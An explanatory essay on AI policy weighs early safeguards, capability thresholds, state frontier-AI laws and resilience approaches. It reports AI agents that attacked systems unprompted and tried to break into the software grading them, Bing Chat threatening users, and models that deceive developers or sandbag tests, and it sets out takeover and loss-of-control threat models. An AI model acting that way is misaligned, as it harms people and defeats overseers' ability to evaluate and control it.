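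The model assumes that a late safeguard works as well as an early one. In practice, a late one might work better, because people would understand the danger, or be useless, because the weights would already be on thousands of computers. The model also assumes that every warning is true and every safeguard is harmless, whereas real governments respond to false alarms and write rules that do damage. It has only one decision-maker, so it leaves out rivals who might carry on regardless. It includes only two choices, but many real proposals fall between them. For example, a government could spend 1 now on incident reporting to raise its chance of a timely warning. Finally, the model puts extinction on the same scale as the cost of a safeguard, which some philosophers would reject.

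### How self-improving AI could leave less time

Much of the recent urgency comes from the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore build one better than itself, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Recursive self-improvement is the current name for an AI system designing and building its own successor.

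Faster AI progress is a reason to act sooner because institutions do not speed up with it. If a government needs two years to pass a law, then at the doubling times of four to seven months that the UN panel reported, AI agents will handle tasks 11 to 64 times as long by the time the law passes. In the worked example, faster progress lowers q because a warning that would once have come two years before the harm might come only a few months before it.

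*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic's research institute in June 2026, gives the fullest public evidence from inside a company. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that lines of code almost certainly overstate the real gain. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Its model from May 2025 averaged about a threefold speed-up, and a model from April 2026 averaged about a 52-fold speed-up. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

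These results support acceleration better than they support full self-improvement, which would also require AI to decide what is worth working on. Anthropic tested that kind of judgement on 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone in an unproductive direction. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared the researcher's next step with a model's suggestion. It rated the best model's suggestion higher 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

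METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, made a later estimate. According to Salvaggio, METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. METR attached "substantial uncertainty" to the estimate. Anthropic had commissioned the report and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders cannot check the figure. Salvaggio also points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to look as if it was accelerating.

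Even if AI does accelerate research, the slowest part of the process limits the speed of the whole, a principle known in computing as Amdahl's law. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old pace, research could never go more than ten times as fast, no matter how fast the machines became. Anthropic's engineers already cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. The company thinks the most likely future is one where AI does most of the development while people continue to set the direction. It considers a stall unlikely, and full self-improvement possible but not inevitable. Its main fear about full self-improvement is that small faults in today's models could compound as the models build their successors, until people lose control.

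Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that the change has already begun and that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026. Amodei is also concerned about an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to break into the software grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), the sponsors draw a similar lesson from such incidents, using the phrase "warning shot".

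Amodei and the legislators think a warning like the one in the worked example has arrived. They are asking governments to act on a near miss, when there is evidence of danger but no disaster yet. Their position depends less on philosophical argument than Bostrom's does.

### What the calls of 2025 and 2026 ask for

Public calls for early action share much of this reasoning, but they ask for very different things. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter's signatories wanted powerful AI systems to be developed "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive", according to the copy on Longterm Wiki. Amodei thinks such a pause made little sense at the time, because the models of 2023 could not act as coherent agents or deceive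 anyone in a serious way, so researchers would have had little to study during it. If he is right, a safeguard can come too early to be useful.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call for the strictest safeguards. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems through training and cannot choose what the systems end up wanting. They argue that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would pursue those wants at people's expense and win. They do not trust tests on weaker systems, because the first real test would be the first system able to defeat humanity, and nobody could repeat it. They want an international treaty that stops progress towards superintelligence. Governments would monitor advanced chips, and anyone outside the monitoring system could be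 limited to as few as eight of the best chips of 2024. As a last resort, governments would destroy a data centre that was violating the treaty.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, the other numbers in the calculation matter little. At a 90% chance of catastrophe, waiting would be the better choice in the worked example only if a usable warning were almost certain. Their case therefore depends on whether anyone can justify being that confident of catastrophe. The weak point is the inference that, because developers cannot choose exactly what a system wants, it will want something that kills everyone.

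In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute gathered signatures for its "Statement on Superintelligence", which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. This would reverse the burden of proof by requiring developers to show safety instead of requiring governments to show danger.

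A month earlier, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* had urged governments to agree on prohibitions with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. More than 200 people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*. The organisers gave examples of what to prohibit but left the choice to governments, and Gizmodo's *AI experts urgently call on governments to think about maybe doing something* treats that choice as the hard part. Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* found no concrete international agreements.

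Journalists have sometimes reported the calls of 2026 as stronger than they were. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, wrote that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause. But in the sentence from June that Scientific American quoted, Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause". Anthropic expected to use that option if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It admits that verification would be difficult, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides.

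In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI research. By 4 August, the petition had more than 1,300 signatories, according to *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Office of Josh Gottheimer, 2026). The signatories did not ask any company to slow down at that point (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why in its title. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that slows alone falls behind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording.

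Governments made their own appeal in September, and the President of the Republic of Finland published it as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders and ministers who signed it wanted:

- companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks;
- governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise;
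- UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The list published on 21 September has signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, and other leaders could still join. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the Finnish list. Without the United States and China, which have most of the leading developers, the signatories could set standards for models sold in their markets but could not control how fast anyone builds them.

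The Future of Life Institute wanted more than calls for pacing. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the leaders' calls but asked for practical solutions. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, wanted immediate limits on this practice.

Company leaders became more specific on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report that the outline for this legislation includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to develop the next one. A generation that would otherwise take four months would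 then take six or seven.

On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI also wants developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold, which is close to an if-then commitment. In a commentary on the piece, Downes (2026) calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". Evolving limits could amount to no limits if developers decide when they evolve.

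| Call | What its backers want | Would anyone have to slow down now? |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025 | A treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence | Yes, every frontier developer |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | An enforced international list of prohibitions by the end of 2026 | Only those doing what governments prohibit |
| "Statement on Superintelligence", October 2025 | A ban until there is scientific consensus and public support | Yes, anyone working towards superintelligence |
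| Anthropic, June 2026 | The option of a slowdown that all sides can verify | No |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for building the tools to slow down | No |
| Government leaders, September 2026 | Mandatory testing, common standards and perhaps an international institution | No, though testing could delay a release |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Legislation that includes speed limits | Yes, between generations of models |
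| OpenAI, November 2026 | Evolving limits, and safeguards before each threshold | Only at a threshold |

Most of the 2026 proposals are much less burdensome than a halt, and several would only prepare for a slowdown. They can therefore be reasonable even if catastrophe is far less likely than Yudkowsky and Soares believe. However, the preparations would protect people only if someone later used them.

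Critics also object to who is asking for safeguards. David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb fixed compliance costs that small ones can't. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race it proposed to slow. Neither criticism shows that the danger is unreal. Sacks's point means the safeguard may cost more than its backers admit, and Karpf's is a reason for legislators to set the limits. VandeHei and Allen report that by early December, Amodei's first appeal had led to no new laws or real enforcement.

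### The objection that precaution forbids everything

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argued that a strict precautionary principle, one that bars any step that might cause serious harm, is paralysing. Both regulation and its absence might cause serious harm, so the principle forbids both. Delaying AI, for example, might delay medical cures. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Deaths from such delays are also irreversible, so a strict principle would forbid both developing AI and delaying it.

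Defenders of precaution usually answer by giving up the strict rule. In "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits precaution to cases where people cannot assign reliable probabilities, care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the safe option, and face unacceptable outcomes from the other options. The threats must also be realistic. Existential risk from AI meets the first condition fairly well. The second is harder to meet because the possible gains include cures for major diseases.

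Comparing the losses on each side works better. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a figure invented for illustration, each year of delay would lead to six million more deaths. Extinction would kill about eight billion people. A one-year delay would therefore save more lives than it loses if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. That is a small reduction if the risk is anywhere near Ord's one in ten. But if a less careful rival uses the year to catch up, the delay could leave the danger unchanged and still lead to six million deaths.

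Some safeguards could themselves cause a catastrophe. Bostrom has compared inventions to balls drawn from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He has suggested very strong global governance as a possible defence. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that empowering such a global government would probably increase existential risk overall. A permanent world tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe. This is a serious objection to worldwide control of computing, but a much weaker one to a testing requirement that a parliament can repeal.

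The sociologist Steve Fuller makes a broader complaint in an essay for the IEET, a technology think tank. He finds Bostrom's outlook "precautionary rather than proactionary", meaning that Bostrom concentrates on preventing the worst and neglects the opportunities that risk opens up. Lost opportunities do count against a safeguard, but they count for less when the risk is of losing everything, because people who survive can return to most missed opportunities later.

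### The objection that tiny probabilities could justify anything

Pascal argued that even a doubter should believe in God, because the reward for being right is infinite. In another passage for the IEET, Fuller likens reasoning about existential risk to this wager, since the huge stakes make up for the low probability. The worry is that anyone who could imagine a large enough disaster could demand almost any sacrifice. Bostrom's 2013 paper puts the number of future lives at stake at 10^16 or more, so lowering the risk by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. In the worked example, if the loss were a billion instead of 1,000, the safeguard would be worth buying even at odds of one in 80 million.

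The people calling for early action do not think the probability of extinction is tiny, though their estimates are guesses. Their argument also does not depend on counting future generations. A 2% chance of extinction would mean 160 million expected deaths among people alive today, and even a chance of one in a thousand would mean eight million. Governments spend heavily to prevent much smaller losses.

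Appeals to huge stakes can also be used against safeguards. A critic could say that a global safeguard has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a permanent tyranny, and demand that governments abandon it for that reason. The decision would then depend on comparing two tiny probabilities, neither of which anyone knows. A sensible defence is to require evidence of a mechanism before giving a danger any weight, which is roughly Gardiner's condition that threats be realistic.

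Fuller also objects on factual grounds that people are neither powerful enough to annihilate all of humanity nor too weak to recover from their mistakes. If so, the loss is smaller than Bostrom assumes, and trial and error remains possible, though the errors could do terrible harm. Past recoveries support Fuller, but they were from plagues, wars and human errors, none of which could plan against the survivors. Loss of control meets the requirement for a realistic mechanism better than it did in 2023, because models have since broken into real systems during testing. The later steps, from a break-in to an irreversible disaster, still rest on argument.

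## The view that safeguards should be tied to measured capabilities

Supporters of the middle position in the debate over when to apply safeguards want developers and governments to decide now which abilities would be dangerous and to prepare safeguards, but to apply them only when tests show that a model has one of those abilities or is getting close. This position relies on the fact that people who disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is can still agree on what a company should do if its model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

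Such a promise is called an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release, or even further development, until they are. People can support this whether they expect dangerous models next year or never, since in the first case the safeguards will come soon and in the second the developer will have to do little more than run the tests. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through that marriage.

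Companies took up the idea quickly. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the first such policy appeared in September 2023, and Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. OpenAI wrote its policy in December 2023, well before its models approached the policy's thresholds. It had already defined the "high" and "critical" thresholds when it later concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in a new model. Earlier models had reached only the lower "high" threshold.

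### What the tests have to achieve

The invented numbers used earlier to compare acting now with waiting can also show when this approach is worthwhile. With a 2% chance of losing 1,000, and a safeguard that costs 10 and removes 80% of the harm, the average total cost was 14 for acting now and 20 for waiting with no chance of a warning.

Suppose a developer spends 2 on preparation and tests, and the remaining 8 only if the tests indicate danger. If the danger is real, the tests detect it in time with probability t, in which case the developer spends the 8 and still loses 200. If the tests miss it, the loss is 1,000.

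**cost of the if-then approach = 2 + 0.02 × (1,000 − 792t)**

With perfect tests this comes to about 6, less than half the cost of acting now. The if-then approach is better than acting now as long as the tests catch a real danger at least slightly more than half the time. Below that rate, the developer would do better to install the safeguard at once.

False alarms also raise the average cost, by about 1.6 if the tests raise the alarm in a fifth of the cases where there is no danger. If the tests always raise the alarm, the approach costs 14, the same as acting now, because the developer always buys the safeguard. The case for the middle position therefore depends heavily on how good the tests are, and they would have to be better if the possible loss were much larger.

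### One biological threshold, from threat to monitoring

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is one company's procedure for tying safeguards to measured capabilities. Version 3.1, published in April, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and a combined area for AI research and misalignment. The weapons area includes the threshold most relevant to biological misuse.

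The procedure starts with a description of the threat. Karnofsky describes an AI model that replaces an expert adviser. Few people have the expertise to make a biological weapon, and even fewer of them want to. A model that could answer questions at every stage and diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph would give an expert's help to anyone who could use it. Google DeepMind analyzes the main foreseeable routes to such harm and looks for the smallest set of abilities a model would need to make them possible.

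That set becomes the threshold, which the company calls a critical capability level. A model reaches it if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The definition doesn't specify a number of deaths or a success rate. Karnofsky's example includes numbers, which makes it easier to dispute. He imagines an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and sets the threshold at something like a 10% chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In April, Google DeepMind also added a lower "tracked" level for attacks that could do significant but not severe harm.

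The ideal test would give some novices the model and others only a search engine, then compare how many in each group made a weapon. Nobody can run that test, so Karnofsky describes substitutes. Volunteers can attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless microbe. A human expert can answer volunteers' messages as a future AI might, and researchers can then turn the transcripts into questions for real models. The cheapest substitute is a written biology exam.

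Most of these tests are easier than making a weapon, so a model that fails a biology exam probably can't advise a weapon-maker, but one that passes may not be able to either. Testers also have to try hard to get a model's best performance, because an attacker would. Google DeepMind says this is why it seeks to give models suitable tools and computing power during its tests.

A company can't run every test every week, so it needs a safety margin. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds", meant to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The right margin depends on the speed of progress. Suppose the critical level is a score of 100, full assessments happen every six months, and the safeguards take another three months to build. If scores double every seven months, the company has to set the alert threshold at about 41 to have nine months before the model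 reaches 100. If they double every four months, it has to set the threshold at about 21. A company willing to hold back a finished model can accept a later alert, because it can delay the release until the safeguards are ready. Real scores rarely grow this smoothly, which is a reason to make the margin wider.

When a model sets off an alert, the company examines how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response. If staff judge that it is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, they can move the alert threshold instead of adding safeguards. That is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the company moved the threshold for that reason or because the old one was inconvenient.

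For a model that reaches the critical level, one set of safeguards protects the weights from theft. Google DeepMind recommends a security level designed to withstand insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, with measures such as background checks and a round-the-clock incident team. It does not ask for protection against the strongest state hackers here, because it considers the people who would gain most from the model's biological advice unlikely to be able to steal it. The other set limits what users can get from the model. The company can train the model to refuse requests, monitor use, close accounts, check users' identities and pay people who report ways around the safeguards. Red teams then test whether they can still get the dangerous advice.

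At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body decides on release after reviewing a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It may consider how well the safeguards held up, how many people will use the model and how often people have attempted similar misuse. It may also count the release as adding little risk if a competitor's public model is equally capable and less protected. This reasoning is sound for a single release, since an attacker would use the other model. But if every company reasons this way, safeguards across the industry would tend to fall to the level of the least careful company.

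For biological misuse, Google DeepMind requires this judgement only before external release, and its staff may keep using and developing the model in the meantime. Karnofsky's stricter example would bar a company from even storing such a model until it could keep terrorists from obtaining the weights.

After release, the company watches for incidents and updates the safety case if an incident undermines it. It also checks later versions of the model and repeats the full assessment when one is substantially more capable.

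In July 2026, Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said that the company would not launch a model that reached a critical level without appropriate safeguards, and that no model had done so, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that at the end of September, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being. The biological and chemical part of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) follows the procedure closely, moving from threat modelling to assessments against both levels, then to outside testing and a check on whether the model recognised the tests or deliberately underperformed.

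### Rules that produce evidence

A capability threshold is useful only if somebody collects the evidence to tell whether a model has crossed it. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that governments should pursue "highly committal" policies only for risks that meet a high standard of evidence. They also called for more testing, incident reporting and monitoring.

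Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell's *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that companies have little reason to publish the evidence they hold, so a government that waits for proof before requiring disclosure may never get the proof. Their example is Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that sometimes threatened its users in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so other developers lost the chance to learn from it. Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's tactics in the 1960s, and object that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had industry ties that the article did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't show that its argument is wrong.

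The two groups are closer than this suggests, because some rules commit a government to more than others. A substantive rule limits what a developer may do, for example by banning the release of certain models. A process rule governs how the developer works, for example by requiring it to test a model and publish the results. Casper and colleagues want process rules now because the evidence is thin. A reporting duty can be worth having even if the danger turns out to be imaginary, since the reports would reveal that.

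Governments can produce evidence in several ways. They can require tests before release and disclosure of who paid the testers and how much access they had. They can run a database of incidents, as the United States has planned for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They can also protect outside researchers, who have to try to break a model's safeguards to test them, which many companies' terms of service forbid. In May 2024, 350 researchers and advocates asked for a legal safe harbour for researchers who follow agreed rules and responsibly report what they find.

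Governments could also base if-then rules on evidence produced this way. Legislators who disagree about when a dangerous ability will appear could still agree in advance on which test result would trigger a stricter law.

### How the procedure became law

The recent laws on frontier AI are mostly process rules, and they borrow heavily from the companies' own frameworks. The companies also borrow from the laws. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how the company's existing practices fit California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. It uses "systemic risk" for both what California calls catastrophic risk and the EU's broader category.

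The EU Code's Safety and Security chapter is the most detailed version. A company that signs it has to:

- identify systemic risks, including the four that the Code specifies, and describe how each could lead to harm;
- analyse them with model tests, other research and estimates of likelihood and severity;
- decide whether they are acceptable, using measurable risk tiers with a safety margin;
- apply safety and security measures, and hold back if the risk is still unacceptable;
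- report to the EU's AI Office on each model, and on serious incidents.

The company defines the tiers and decides what is acceptable, but it must justify both to the AI Office. The AI Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, whether or not the provider signs. That obligation has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later.

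California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards it applies. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model, and submit summaries of the risks from using its models internally to the state. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

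SB 53 makes the promises in a company's published framework binding, but it does not itself prohibit the release of a model that crosses a threshold. If the framework rules out release above a certain level, releasing such a model breaks the law, but if it only promises that senior staff will consider the matter, the company complies by having them consider it. The company can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

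New York's legislature first passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that would have barred developers from deploying any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with legislators. The amended law replaced the ban with process requirements, following California's approach. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

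The state sponsors who issued the "warning shot" statement in September 2026 described themselves as the lawmakers behind the country's three strongest frontier AI safety laws, those of California, New York and Illinois. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Act's core duties as borrowed from the other two states. Illinois adds an annual independent audit.

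The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that preceded final passage bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer publishes the report with redactions. The audit checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, including the duty to comply with its own framework. But the audits check companies against "their own standards", as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every year.

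| Law | In force in early December 2026? | Who sets the capability thresholds? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Yes | The company, subject to the Code's rules on tiers and margins | The AI Office, and outside evaluators with some exceptions |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | The company | State authorities, with no compulsory audit |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, from January 2027 | The company | State authorities, with no compulsory audit |
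| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | No, disclosure from January 2027, frameworks and audits from January 2028 | The company | State authorities and an independent auditor |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws a de facto national standard because developers sell the same models across the country. The laws standardise the paperwork, but Google and OpenAI can still define a dangerous level of biological ability differently.

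### Companies set their own lines

The most serious weakness in the approach is that a company under commercial pressure can set its threshold high, choose a lenient test, or rewrite the framework when a profitable model nears the threshold. A commentary titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the new lower thresholds and stronger security but found that the framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability".

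Karnofsky defends self-regulation only as a temporary arrangement. In 2024 nobody knew where the thresholds belonged or which tests were practical, and a legislature could have written a bad guess into law. Companies could experiment first, auditors and standards bodies could follow, and regulators could eventually impose stricter rules than companies would choose. Karnofsky thought that might be possible in as little as two years or so. Governments did legislate within about that time, but they mostly required companies to have thresholds without saying what they should be, and that question is still unsettled.

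Karnofsky suggests that early commitments include an escape clause that lets a company stop complying if a rival outside the system is close to building a more capable model. The clause makes it easier for a company to sign, but the commitment then lapses in the sort of race that might cause an accident. The state sponsors, who wrote the laws that rely on company thresholds, evidently don't think those laws are enough. Their New York State Assembly statement calls on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a firmer commitment, a joint "pacing framework" that outsiders can verify.

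Established safety engineering, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues describe it in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), starts with an organisation's goals and its criteria for acceptable risk, such as a rule that no single failure may cause a death, rather than with measured capabilities. Staff then identify what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how bad it would be, compare the estimates with the criteria, and reduce the risk until it meets them. Ziosi and colleagues find that the new practices for frontier AI often don't match this process and may undermine it.

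Google DeepMind's framework bases its thresholds on what a model can do, which is only one component of risk, and leaves acceptable risk to be judged case by case. It also lets staff choose the specific safeguards after a model has reached a threshold. Some of this is excusable, because nobody has data on AI-assisted epidemics comparable to the failure rates that aircraft designers can look up for parts. Still, a company could state in advance how much risk it would accept, even if it could only estimate roughly whether a model met that standard.

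### Threats that nobody has listed

The procedure begins with a description of a threat, so it offers little protection against one that nobody has described. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. The task is unusually hard for general-purpose models because a model's capabilities change with the instructions, tools and other software people combine it with.

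Past success can make the gap harder to notice. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that those flights helped engineers discount warnings. Developers might likewise discount warnings about a model that has passed every test on their company's list.

Karnofsky accepts that today's lists may look badly chosen in a few years, but replies that many threats call for the same safeguards. If a company protects its weights from theft out of concern about biological weapons, it also protects them from thieves with purposes nobody foresaw. This is a good answer for general safeguards but a poor one for a filter on virology questions, which would do nothing to stop trading agents from setting off a bank run, for example. The EU Code partly addresses this problem by requiring companies to look for risks beyond the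 four it specifies and to keep monitoring after release.

### Harm from many models at once

Suppose twenty companies each release an office assistant that is far below every capability threshold. Together, the assistants replace a large share of junior office jobs, and fewer people learn the skills that senior jobs require. Every company could still follow its framework and pass every audit, because no single model did anything dangerous.

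Capability thresholds would not help here, and Karnofsky doesn't claim they would. He recommends them for a small number of distinct catastrophes that people could prevent, and suggests that society may do better to notice and respond to harms that build up through many small incidents. On this view, a government that adopted only these thresholds would have no plan for most of what Bengio and colleagues call systemic risk.

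Biological misuse can be missed in the same way. An attacker might get help with one step from one company's model and with the next from another's, even though neither model is near the critical level. Each company would see only the conversation with its own model. Incident reports to a common authority could reveal some of these patterns, and the Illinois bill requires the state's emergency agency to publish anonymised totals every year from 2029. But developers have to report only critical safety incidents, such as deaths, stolen weights that lead to injury, and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways, so the totals would not show a slow fall in junior hiring.

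## The view that resilience and correction work better than prediction

Capability thresholds protect people only from dangers that somebody has already described. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that most attempts to prevent harm share this weakness, and that societies usually become safer by making mistakes, recovering and learning from them.

Wildavsky called the two strategies anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means that a central authority predicts dangers and tries to prevent them before they do damage. Resilience is the ability to cope with unexpected dangers after they appear. *Resilience vs. Anticipation* (marhar, 2007), a blog post, reposted Wildavsky's medical example from *Reason* magazine, in which a ban on certain drugs is anticipation, while an industry that can invent new drugs is a source of resilience because it can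 respond to diseases nobody foresaw.

Resilience depends on general resources such as money, knowledge, trained people and spare capacity, which people can move to wherever the trouble is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 10 to spend and faces ten equally likely dangers, exactly one of which will happen and cause a loss of 100. The country can guard against specific dangers for 5 each, removing 90% of the harm from each one, or spend all 10 on general reserves that remove 40% of the harm from any danger. If it guards against two dangers, it has a 20% chance of having picked the right one, and its average loss is 82. With general reserves, the loss is 60. But if experts could narrow the list to four dangers, guarding against two of them would reduce the average loss to 55, which is better than general reserves would do.

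Wildavsky accepted that anticipation works better when people can predict a danger and know how to prevent it. Biological weapons may be such a danger. He also doubted that prevention removes as much risk as it seems to. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), he and the anthropologist Mary Douglas argued that suppressing a risk in one place often moves it to another, where people are less used to it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

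David Collingridge, a British academic, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why prediction tends to fail when it would be most useful. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what it will do. By the time they find out, businesses, habits and other technologies depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. Morozov (2012) describes this in *The Collingridge Dilemma* as a trade-off between knowing a technology's impact and being able to influence it.

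Better forecasting can't fully remove the trade-off. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a young technology is still changing, and that many of its effects appear only when people use it on a large scale. One of Collingridge's examples was a British royal commission of the early twentieth century, which thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

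People who want early safeguards conclude from Collingridge's dilemma that governments should act while change is still easy. People who favour resilience conclude that rules written that early will address the wrong problems. Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that people can easily correct later. That advice counts against proposals on both sides, including a world licensing authority that nobody could abolish and the publication of a powerful model's weights, which nobody can recall. Many supporters of resilience like open-weight models because they let users switch suppliers, which is also a kind of correction, but switching doesn't undo the release of the weights.

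### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for applying this approach to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They still consider AI important, and compare it with electricity and the internet.

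Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on a distinction between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is what it can change in the world. A model might be able to analyze payment systems better than any banker, but it has no power over payments until it gets access to a bank's computers. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they respond to the fear of recursive self-improvement by saying that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it could not remove them just by improving its own design.

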